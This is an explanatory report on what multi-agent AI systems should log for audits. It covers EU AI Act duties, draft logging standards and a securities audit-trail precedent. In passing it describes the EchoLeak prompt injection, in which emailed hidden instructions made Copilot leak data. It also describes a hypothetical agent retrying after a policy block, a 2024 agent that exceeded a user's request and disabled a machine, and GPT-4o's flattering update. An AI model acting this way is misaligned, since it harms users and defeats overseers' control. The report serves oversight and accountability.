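# What AI Agents Should Log: Designing an Audit Trail for Systems of Many Agents

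## What an audit trail is, and why many agents make it hard to specify

An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not present establish what a system did, on whose authority, and why. AI agents are systems in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software. There is not yet agreement on what their audit trails should contain, and this is hardest to decide when several agents work together.

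*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a typical case. A company's agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for the person it works for. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed inside the company. The company has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues believe most operators today could not answer these questions with confidence, though their evidence comes from open-source projects rather than commercial deployments, where such complaints probably matter most.

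### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and puts out text. On its own it cannot send an email or read a database. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, meaning outside software such as a search engine, a mail server or a company database. The program that runs the loop is the harness. (Some authors call it, or part of it, the scaffold.)

*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on multi-agent systems, describes the usual loop. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's goal, the model's role, and a list of tools with the format for requesting each one. The model replies with plain text or with a tool call, which is a request in that format, for example to run a search or send a message. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The loop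 repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. Some loops end after a few calls, while others run to thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, may or may not reach the log.

Memory also comes from outside the model. Recent exchanges stay in the prompt. Older material goes into a store, often a database that the harness searches by similarity, and the harness pastes what it finds back into the prompt. So a sentence that an agent saved in March can change what it does in June, and a log of the June run may contain that sentence without recording its source.

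The harness also manages credentials, decides whether a tool call goes through, and usually writes the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) stresses that none of these functions belongs to the model alone. Two companies can therefore run the same model and keep very different records of what it did.

### How agents are combined

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass each other tasks, messages or data. Often an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, splits a job among sub-agents with narrower roles, such as planner, coder or tester. The designer does not have to fix the number of sub-agents in advance. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that an agent could call copies of itself, or even train or program another agent, and that there were no methods for determining when it had done so.

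Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. They exchange messages or read and write shared state, which can be files, memory or databases. Raza and colleagues describe a session in ChatDev, a system that simulates a software team, in which an error in a shared planning module produced a faulty design. The planner, coder and tester agents all approved one another's output, so the fault went uncorrected.

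The agents may belong to different companies, as when one firm's purchasing agent deals with another firm's sales agent. There may also be many of them. The run behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved about 1,200 agents.

Whoever delegates a task also passes on the authority to do it. For example, a person instructs an agent, which passes part of the work to a second agent. The second agent picks a skill (a packaged set of instructions or code), the skill calls a tool, and the tool contacts an outside service. A human may approve a step along the way. This sequence of people and agents is the delegation chain, and it is often what an investigator most wants to recover.

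### Logs for debugging, for monitoring and for audit

A log is any automatic record of events in a running system. For a single agent, the fullest kind is the transcript, the complete text of a run, including prompts, outputs, tool calls and results. Developers often work with more structured records called spans and traces. A span records one operation, such as a tool call, and a trace links the spans of one job across all the components that took part. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, notes that the logging software provides the structure (which span belongs under which, which model ran), while most of the contents are free text.

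Three groups want different things from such records. A developer debugging a run wants its details, the errors, and the state of the environment, and can often run the job again. An operator monitoring a run wants to know whether something is going wrong in time to stop it. Monitoring does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging service whose filter deletes harmful content immediately, which doesn't require keeping everyone's chats. Some cloud providers already offered business customers language models without logging, subject to live monitoring for abuse, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

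An outside auditor arrives later and may have no reason to trust the company. According to Shi and DiFranzo, the auditor needs provenance, permissions, the versions of the policies in force at the time, and the decisions made under them.

In the email example, suppose the log has one entry showing that the agent queried the customer records and another showing that it sent a message, and both calls succeeded. That is enough for a developer who wants to know whether the mail tool works. But Nian and colleagues suppose that the agent had first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. With only the two entries, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from a retry that got round the policy. Adding the full text of the sent email would not help, because the missing evidence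 concerns the block and the approval.

The term "audit trail" should therefore refer only to a log, or several linked logs, from which an outsider can reconstruct and check what happened.

Published descriptions of agent systems focus heavily on what developers need. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agents, 46 of them research papers, for the parts of the harness that bear on accountability. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, points at which someone could stop an action in 6, and a check independent of the agent in 4. They had picked documents rich in detail about how systems run, so the sample is not representative, and a company may well have controls that it does not publish. Still, a designer who copies what is publicly available will mostly copy debugging logs.

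### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system meets it when an auditor can tell whether its actions kept to policy and who or what was responsible for any breach. Auditability means that the system creates, keeps and makes available enough reliable evidence for an auditor to reach those findings. Auditing is the work of piecing together from that evidence what happened, comparing it with the policy and naming those responsible. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

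To make the middle term precise, they write the verdict of a defensible audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee of integrity that protects the evidence. An auditor who cannot fill one of these places has either an incomplete verdict or one that nobody should trust.

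The finding ν can also take a third value, undecidable. Suppose a rule requires user approval before an agent uses a certain tool. If the log format has no field for approvals, no auditor can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove this as a proposition and admit that it is not deep, but in practice it means that before choosing the fields, a designer has to know the questions an audit must answer.

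The scheme covers only rules that a machine can check. It excludes rules like "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", though a complaint like the one about the email may well depend on such a rule. Nian and colleagues also have not yet used this method to carry out a complete audit of a deployed system. The definitions are useful even without such an audit, but the claim that the five conditions suffice is supported by argument and has not been tested in practice.

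Shi and DiFranzo use the word accountability in a wider sense, in which someone is accountable when a forum can question them, judge them and require correction. A log may be evidence in that procedure but does not replace it. An operator could hold a perfect technical trace while the passenger whose booking an agent cancelled has no notice of the action, no reference number for it and no way to have it put right. Shi and DiFranzo seem right about this, and it also affects the design of the log, because nobody can easily match a complaint to the record unless the passenger has an identifier to quote.

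### Where the question comes from

The idea of an audit trail for AI predates today's agents. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined one as a traceable log of steps in a system's operation, and potentially in its design and testing. It noted that safety-critical industries had strong precedents for audit trails, but that the mechanism was not yet mature in AI. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) observed that no standards covered the range of AI applications, though work was under way in particular fields such as automated vehicles.

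In January 2024, Chan and colleagues wanted governments and the public to have "visibility" into AI agents, meaning information about who uses them, and where, why and how. They proposed three measures: identifiers to mark an agent's actions as coming from an agent, live monitoring to catch problems as they occur, and activity logs to record certain inputs and outputs for use after an incident. Both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose tools it uses could keep such logs, with separate categories for information such as tool use, internal reasoning and memory.

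They deliberately left open how much to record, and said they were offering a range of options rather than an answer. A company might keep high-level summaries, or samples of them, while a regulator might require every detail of an agent's behaviour, especially in a high-risk setting. More detail makes a log more useful, but it also costs more to keep, takes more expertise to analyse and intrudes further on privacy. The right level therefore depends on which behaviour the log is meant to track, the budget and how much loss of privacy is acceptable.

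Later writers differ on what to log. Raza and colleagues, with the EU AI Act's traceability requirements in mind, recommend logging each decision, action, plan and message between agents, along with the time, the agent's identity and role, the prompt and a rationale. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also lists many events, from permission checks to memory updates, but argues that logging must be selective because the contents may be sensitive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but describes practices for multi-agent systems as still a subject of research.

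### What changes with many agents

With one agent and one operator, the main decision is how much detail to log. Several agents create problems that more detail does not solve and may make worse. Agents influence each other through routes that no single log covers, no one party sees the whole system, and more detailed records expose more people.

Raza and colleagues give an example of the first of these. In a customer-support system, an agent that talked to customers put sarcastic feedback into a stored buffer. A second agent later used the buffer to adjust how the system conducted its dialogues, and the system began to answer in an inappropriate tone. The agents did not need to exchange a message for this to happen. The first agent's log would show a harmless-looking write, and the second agent's log would show an ordinary read. To connect the two entries, an investigator has to know that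 the second agent read the text the first had written.

Delegation causes a similar problem. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the system chose the skill during the run. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across the research they surveyed, with logging methods capturing each agent's own activity well and the interactions between agents less consistently. They argue that a record must preserve the relation between the two ends of an exchange as well as the ends themselves.

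An investigator needs the causal order of events, meaning which events could have influenced which others. Timestamps are a poor substitute because clocks on different machines disagree, and an earlier event need not have affected a later one.

The second difficulty is that different parties can record different things. Chan and colleagues explain that the company running an agent can generally see all its outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its tool. When agents from several companies work together, each company has only part of the record. Information also goes missing in ordinary use, when people copy an agent's output into a report or a ticketing system without recording which agent produced it.

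Even the piece that a company holds may be unreliable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite. A tamper-evident log would let anyone who checks it detect later changes, but it would not reveal events that the harness never recorded. For those, an investigator needs a separate record of the same run, kept by a party outside the harness, such as a tool provider.

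Each of these repairs requires more parties to hold more records, which affects the people those records describe. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a complete log may contain the full task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data that the agent retrieved, and details of the agent's access rights, which makes the log a valuable target for attackers. Chan and colleagues write that if people come to have agents act for them in most of their affairs, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. The logs may also cover people who never used an agent, such as the customers in the company's database.

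Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. An audit trail fits that principle badly, because nobody knows in advance which incident it will be needed for. Raza and colleagues recommend logging every decision with its prompt, and also purging users' personal details from an agent's memory once it has answered the query, but they don't discuss what happens to the copy of those details in the log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not claim to resolve it. One open problem they list is how several parties, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

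## What laws and standards already require

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains the best-known legal duty to log what an AI system does. It sets the purposes of the log and a minimum time for keeping it, but for nearly every kind of system it leaves the company that builds the system to decide what to record. Two technical standards on logging are meant to give more guidance, but both mostly leave that choice to the company too, with instructions to base it on a risk assessment.

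### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The duty covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, education, critical infrastructure or law enforcement (Annex III of the Act), or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). An agent that answers a company's email would usually fall into neither category, so the Act's logging articles would not apply.

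According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The rule concerns how the provider builds the system. (The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.) The logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

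- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone may have substantially modified it;
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows how the system performs once it is in use;
- monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer.

The article's three purposes for logging do not include finding out who was responsible for a particular harm or on whose authority the system acted. Events that bear on those questions will often be relevant to one of the purposes anyway, but a provider who reads the article narrowly could fail to log some of them.

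Article 12 specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Their logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result.

A fixed list was feasible here because the task is narrow, consisting of a database search and a human check that another article of the Act already requires. Yet even for this task, the only inputs the log must include are those that produced a match, so a provider can comply with a log that contains nothing about the people the system failed to recognise. That protects passers-by, but an auditor could not use such a log to work out how often the system misses someone.

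Two further articles cover how long logs must be kept, but add nothing to what they must contain. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as aai-institute's *record keeping* guide explains.

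The Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that systems in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Agents may soon lose this exemption, since operators often replace the model or add tools, though it isn't obvious which of those changes would count as significant.

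### Two logging standards, neither yet usable as proof of compliance

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Official Journal of the EU has published a reference to one, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. Without such a standard, a provider has to argue from the wording of Article 12 that its system complies.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging. Its European version is *Artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN). prEN 18229-1, which is Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, was written with Article 12 of the Act in mind. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, while prEN 18229-1 refers to it and maps the requirements onto the Act.

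In early June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, now gives the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The number's format suggests that ISO has published the text or is about to, but the entry still marks the European version as a final draft. Luxembourg's official list, Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, lists prEN 18229-1 as under development. CEN has scheduled its publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk rules apply.

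As of December 2026, the only harmonised standard for the Act covered quality management under Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). That standard gives no presumption of conformity for logging.

These delays could affect the standards' content. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC (2025) then announced that, as an exceptional measure, they can publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the enquiry on its draft goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18229-1 takes that route, an objection that it neglects systems of several agents might change only the second edition.

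### Choosing events by risk

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 states in its introduction that developers can define some of the logging in advance but cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. What is important can also change later, including because of interactions with other AI systems. The draft therefore prescribes a procedure in which the organisation must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log.

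CEN's text of the draft groups the triggers for logging into three categories: operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. Monitoring triggers include the detection of an attack or a drift in the model's behaviour. The frequency of logging can also vary; an organisation might log more often during a cyberattack. The draft lists components that a typical entry "can include": a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level.

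The firmest obligations concern documentation. The provider must "explain and justify" its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log, the precision of its timestamps, and any limits due to storage or privacy. It must also specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because memory is full. An auditor who finds an event missing can therefore at least ask why it was not logged.

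VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of both drafts by the German association for electrical engineering, describes the clause on what each entry should contain: error codes and severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

In Nian and colleagues' email case, a log built on this clause would probably show the blocked first attempt and the retry, as long as the designer treated a policy block as an error. The designer might not, because a check that blocks a message is working correctly.

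prEN 18229-1 uses a wide definition of an event, as any change of state or circumstances. A note adds that an expected change which does not occur is also an event. This is useful for agents, because the missing evidence in an investigation is often an approval that nobody gave. Recording it takes some work, however. A program outside the agent has to know that an approval was due and notice that none came.

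Under the draft, the provider also sets a level of traceability based on the hazards it has identified. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the log long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, which may be well beyond six months. The contents page of CEN's draft lists a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

Choosing which events to log by risk lets one standard cover very different systems. A system that sorts job applications and one that controls a water pump have few events in common, so any list that covered both would be very long or very vague. But the method depends on what counts as a risk. In prEN 18229-1, harm means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. An agent that wrongly deletes a company's database or pays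 the wrong supplier may have caused no harm under this definition, so a provider could follow the standard and still have no reason to log the events that led to the mistake.

It also depends on foreseeing risks, which is harder with several agents. In Raza and colleagues' sarcastic feedback case, for example, a risk assessment of the first agent would probably have overlooked an ordinary write to a buffer.

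### Principles and proposals written for agents

The AI Act and the two standards cover AI systems in general. A few other texts address agents directly, but none is binding.

The auditability principle in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* comes closest to assigning responsibility for a joint record. It makes whoever runs the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the record coherent across agents. This is sensible where such a party exists, because the orchestrator hands out the tasks and can attach an identifier to each one, then require the agents to return it with their results. But there may be no orchestrator when agents work as peers, or two when agents from two companies deal with each other.

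In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents and invited comments on topics including how to log agents' actions verifiably and how to tie an action back to the person who authorised it. Identity is a reasonable place to start, because a log entry that names an agent is of little use if several agents share one set of credentials. The paper is only a proposal for work, however, and sets no required log fields.

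One author has also submitted a draft log format for agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The format is an individual draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Designers can borrow from it, but a vendor's claim to follow "the IETF format" would not mean that the IETF had endorsed the format.

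### The Consolidated Audit Trail, where a regulator did fix the contents

Securities trading shows what it takes to set rules for what an audit trail must contain when many parties are involved. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The orders had passed through many brokers and exchanges, whose records used different formats and did not link up. The two federal regulators took nearly five months to publish their reconstruction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a single trail within weeks of the crash. In July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail.

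The rule requires firms to report when they originate or receive an order, route it to another firm, receive a routed order, change or cancel it, and execute it. They must also report how they allocate the shares to accounts afterwards. For each event, the rule specifies the fields they must report, including the time and the material terms of the order.

Suppose a customer places an order with broker A, which routes it to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Broker A reports receiving the order and routing it to B. Broker B reports receiving the order from A and routing it to the exchange. The exchange reports the receipt and the trade. Both parties to every handover therefore report it, and each names the other. Firms may use their own order numbers, because a central repository matches the reports and links them. If B reports nothing, A's report of routing the order to B has no match,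 so the gap is visible.

Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of NIST's time and exchanges within 100 microseconds, though one second is enough for orders that people handle manually. Two brokers' clocks may thus differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is a long time in electronic trading. This matters less when one broker sends an order to another, because the second cannot receive it before the first has sent it, whatever the timestamps show. But if two orders are unrelated, the audit trail may not be enough to establish which came first.

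Brokers began reporting in 2020, four years after the SEC approved the detailed plan. The original design called for customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers, which would have made the repository an attractive target for thieves. In March 2020 the SEC allowed firms to leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most individual customers. Each customer still has a code, so regulators can see that one person was behind several orders and get the name from the broker if they need it.

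Several conditions made this possible. The SEC had authority over every firm that had to report, and all of them were already registered and identifiable. Orders were the only kind of object to follow, and only a few things could happen to them. A central repository existed to receive the reports, or at least the SEC could order the firms to create one.

Some of these conditions also hold for agents inside a single company, which can give every agent an identity, synchronise the clocks and collect the records in one place. Tasks are harder to track, because an agent can split a task, reword it, merge it with another or hand it to a copy of itself, and there is no agreed set of steps that every task goes through. Between companies, most of the remaining conditions fail too. No regulator has authority over everyone who runs an agent, most agents have no registered identity, and nobody operates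 a repository that they all report to.

Even the securities audit trail records only the orders a trading program sent, not the prices it read beforehand. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading programs influenced each other in large part through prices, which everyone could see and react to. Agents influence each other in a similar way through shared files and memory, so a log that copied the securities list would miss one of the most important routes of influence.

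### A shared job under these rules

Suppose an employer in 2028 uses an agent for recruitment, which is a high-risk use. The agent sends applications to another company's agent, which checks the applicants' qualifications against an outside register and writes notes into a shared file. A third agent reads the file and ranks the applicants. One applicant is rejected because a note was wrong, and wants to know how that happened.

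How the AI Act's logging rules apply depends largely on what counts as the system. If one provider sold all three agents as a single product, Article 12 applies to the whole product. If the checking agent is a separate service that the recruitment agent calls, its provider may have marketed it for checking documents in general and may not regard it as high-risk. The employer would then keep its own logs for six months, while the checking company might delete its logs the next day. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. But the Act does not require the two logs to share an identifier, so even if both are kept, someone may have to match them by time and guesswork.

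The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists interacting AI systems as a possible source of log data and gives the handover of decisions as an example. But it requires links between entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Each provider judges this for its own system, so the checking company could reasonably conclude that its agent poses little risk because it only writes notes.

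Under prEN 18229-1, traceability for the purposes of Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that a system was the version on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. All three agents might pass this test even if nobody can show which note lowered the applicant's place in the ranking.

Under the Singapore principle, the employer would have to keep the parts of the record linked if it runs the orchestration layer. The principle does not cover how the employer would get the checking company's internal records if that company runs its own orchestrator. Better agent identity, the subject of NIST's project, would show which agent wrote the note and for whom, but not whether the ranking agent read it. The IETF draft could give both companies a common format if both chose to use it.

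For now, the two companies have to settle these points in their contract. They could take at least one term from the securities rule, requiring each company to record every handover and name the other in the record.

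## Choosing the events and fields to record

The AI Act and the draft standards leave the provider to decide which events to log. A good way to decide is to work backwards from an investigation. The designer lists the questions an investigator will ask, identifies the evidence that would answer each one, and derives the events and fields from that evidence. A field is one item in an event's log entry, such as the name of the tool the agent called.

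### From questions to fields

In Nian and colleagues' email case, an investigator would want to know whether a person approved the email as sent, approved a draft that the agent then changed, or approved nothing. A yes-or-no "approved" field cannot distinguish these three cases. The log needs an entry for the approval that identifies the text the person saw, and an entry for the sending that identifies the text that went out. A hash is enough to identify each text. It is a short code computed from the text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different code. The approval entry also needs at least the person's identity and the time.

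The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down each question with every answer it could have.
2. Name the evidence that would differ between those answers.
3. Find out when that evidence exists and which component holds it.
4. Invent pairs of runs that deserve different answers, and check that they would leave different logs.

The third step is easy to skip, but some evidence doesn't last. A harness may build a prompt, send it and discard it. An administrator may change an agent's permissions the day after an incident, and a log that only points to the current settings will then show the new permissions instead of those the agent had during the incident.

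The fourth step is a test of sufficiency. If L(r) is the log that a run r leaves behind, and q(r) is the correct answer to the question for that run, the log can settle the question only if, for any two runs r₁ and r₂,

L(r₁) = L(r₂) implies q(r₁) = q(r₂).

In the email case, a log that records only "approved: yes" fails the test, because its entries are the same whether or not the agent changed the text after approval. The test catches only the gaps that somebody thinks of, and passing it doesn't mean an investigator would spot the difference among thousands of entries.

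### Questions about causes

For questions about why something went wrong, a designer can start from the framework that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted from accident investigation. In aviation, for example, analysts look behind a pilot's mistake for the conditions, the supervision and the company practices that led to it. For agents, the framework has three groups of causes:

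- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the harness, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague task, a tool that is unavailable or too powerful, or a web page with false information or an attacker's instructions.
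- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent did the job. It may have failed to observe something, to understand it, to choose a sensible course or to carry that course out.

The word "cognitive" is only a label for grouping faults in an agent's behaviour, and does not imply that agents think as people do.

One of their examples is a coding assistant adding the payment service Stripe to a web application. It might overlook existing code and plan to write a duplicate, which is a failure of observation. It might not understand that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly. It might decide to build its own form for card details when Stripe offers a safer one, or write the right code but leave out the error handling.

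An investigator may not be able to tell from the finished code which of these happened. If the assistant duplicated existing code, the investigator needs to know whether the harness had put the original in the prompt. If it had, the model overlooked it. Otherwise, the fault lies in the harness or in how the assistant searched for files, and a better model might have made the same mistake.

Ezell and colleagues match 18 kinds of record to the causes each can reveal. The user's prompt and outside information, such as web pages, help identify contextual factors. Logs from the parts of the harness help identify system factors. The model's actions and responses, its reasoning trace and basic metadata such as timestamps help identify both of these and cognitive errors. The matching should also link the user's prompt and outside information to cognitive errors because, as the duplicate code shows,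 nobody can establish that an agent overlooked something without knowing what it had received. A designer should therefore consider combinations of records as well as single ones.

They advise developers and deployers to store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the other components. Each entry should include a timestamp, anonymised identifiers for the user and session, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. An incident report can contain a redacted log, and investigators can request the fuller version.

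For tools, they add how the agent got access (with the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created itself), what instructions it had for using the tool, and the state of the tool before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The inputs and outputs will already include much of this, but not all. For example, if an agent works in a browser and the log consists of snapshots, the log may not show whether someone had agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

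Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the harness had neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two faults probably need different fixes.

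The case is good evidence that too little information was public, but weaker evidence that the 18 records would be enough, because Ezell and colleagues did not have Copilot's internal records to test this.

### Questions about authority

None of the 18 records is a human approval, and they cover permissions only through a tool's access requirements and the way the agent got access. This is reasonable for a framework about causes, but an audit also has to establish on whose authority the agent acted. The designer therefore has to record what the agent was allowed to do at that moment and under which version of the policy. The log also has to show whether anyone had to approve the action, whether they did, and whether the agent had already tried something similar and been refused.

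An investigator needs the user's original request as well as the agent's technical permissions, because permission to use a tool does not authorize everything the tool can do. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from 2024 in which a user asked an agent only to connect to another computer on his network. The agent went on to change that computer's system and left it unusable. An investigator who saw only the agent's permissions could conclude that nothing improper had happened, because the agent was able to run commands on the machine.

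### Fields for a single agent

The table applies the procedure to one agent. Every entry also needs a timestamp, a run ID and an agent ID. Systems of several agents need further fields to link their records.

| Field | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of the model, harness and system prompt | Did something about the agent change shortly before the incident? | Investigators cannot connect a sudden fault with an update |
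| Assembled prompt (the full text that the harness sent to the model) | What information did the model have when it acted? | Nobody can tell whether the model overlooked a fact or never received it |
| Retrieved content, with its source | Where did a false statement or a hidden instruction come from? | The page or file may have changed before anyone looks at it |
| Tool arguments and results | What exactly did the agent request, and what came back? | The log shows that an email went out, but not to whom or what it contained |
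| Memory changes, with the old text, the new text and the run that made the change | Did something from an earlier run affect this one? | The cause lies in a run that the investigator has no reason to open |
| Permissions in force, with the policy version | Was the agent allowed to do this at the time? | The investigator has to guess from today's settings |
| Human approvals, with the person, the time and the exact action | Did someone with authority agree to this action? | Approved and unapproved actions look the same |
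| Refused or failed actions, with the reason | What did the agent try first, and what stopped it? | A retry that got round a control looks like a clean first attempt |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". The name stayed the same, so a log that recorded only the name could not separate conversations before the update from those after it. OpenAI suspected that several changes which had looked good individually had combined badly.

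The system prompt needs its own version number because a developer can change it without changing the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Each version number must also link to a record of what changed. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering the data, feedback and methods behind the update, and any changes to the harness.

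The designer needs to log both the assembled prompt and the material that went into it, because the harness selects, shortens and combines that material, so the two often differ. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because its prompt left out some of the terminal's error messages. Someone who saw only the terminal's full output could conclude that the model had ignored those messages, while someone who saw only the prompt could conclude that the terminal had never produced them.

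Saving the whole prompt at every step is wasteful, since each prompt mostly repeats the one before. Suppose each step adds k tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the harness removes nothing. The prompts of n steps then total kn(n + 1)/2 tokens. If each of 200 steps adds 500 tokens, the total is about 10 million, of which only 100,000 are new. The harness can instead store each piece of text once and log, for each call, an ordered list of the pieces it sent. It also has to log any cuts or rewrites, or the list will no longer match what the model received.

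The log should list every tool the agent had permission to use, including those it didn't use. Ezell and colleagues count excessive access among the contextual factors, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can use whatever it has access to. An investigator can't establish that an agent had more access than its task needed if the log lists only the tools it called.

The entry for a refused action should record whether a policy check blocked it, a person declined it, an outside service returned an error, or the model itself refused the request. These causes provide different evidence about whether the controls work.

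### What existing logging methods capture

Researchers who build logging software for agents rarely cover the whole table. Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging methods with a scheme that asks where the method observes the agent, what it records and how it captures the information. Ten yes-or-no criteria fill in the scheme:

| Dimension | Criteria |
| --- | --- |
| Where | Whole runs; individual calls to models or tools; exchanges between agents or components |
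| What | Execution context (the agents' identities and changing states); inputs and results; runtime metadata such as times, token counts and costs; reasoning; permission information |
| How | Code built into the harness or framework; interception from outside, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools |

The criteria are fairly strict. A method that logs only an operation's identifier, time and status does not count as recording inputs and results. An agent's identity counts as permission information only if the log also records what determined whether the agent was allowed to take the action.

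By these criteria, methods commonly record inputs, outputs, runtime metadata and execution context, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues describe three methods in their discussion of permissions. Mishra and colleagues send the agents' calls through a shared gateway, which attaches information about delegation and authorisation to each action. Pathak and colleagues include access attributes in their records. Kaptein and colleagues keep the path of the run and the agents' identities, so that a program can check each action against set policies. Going by these descriptions, only the gateway clearly ties an authorisation to the action it covered, so fewer than three of these methods may actually record permissions.

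Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort involved. A logging program can observe a call and its result directly, but someone has to deliberately expose permissions and attach them to the right action. They also warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the log left out. Software can only infer a plausible account of a model's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Permissions are even harder to recover, because a successful call shows only that nothing stopped the agent, and a badly configured system also lets through actions that no one authorised.

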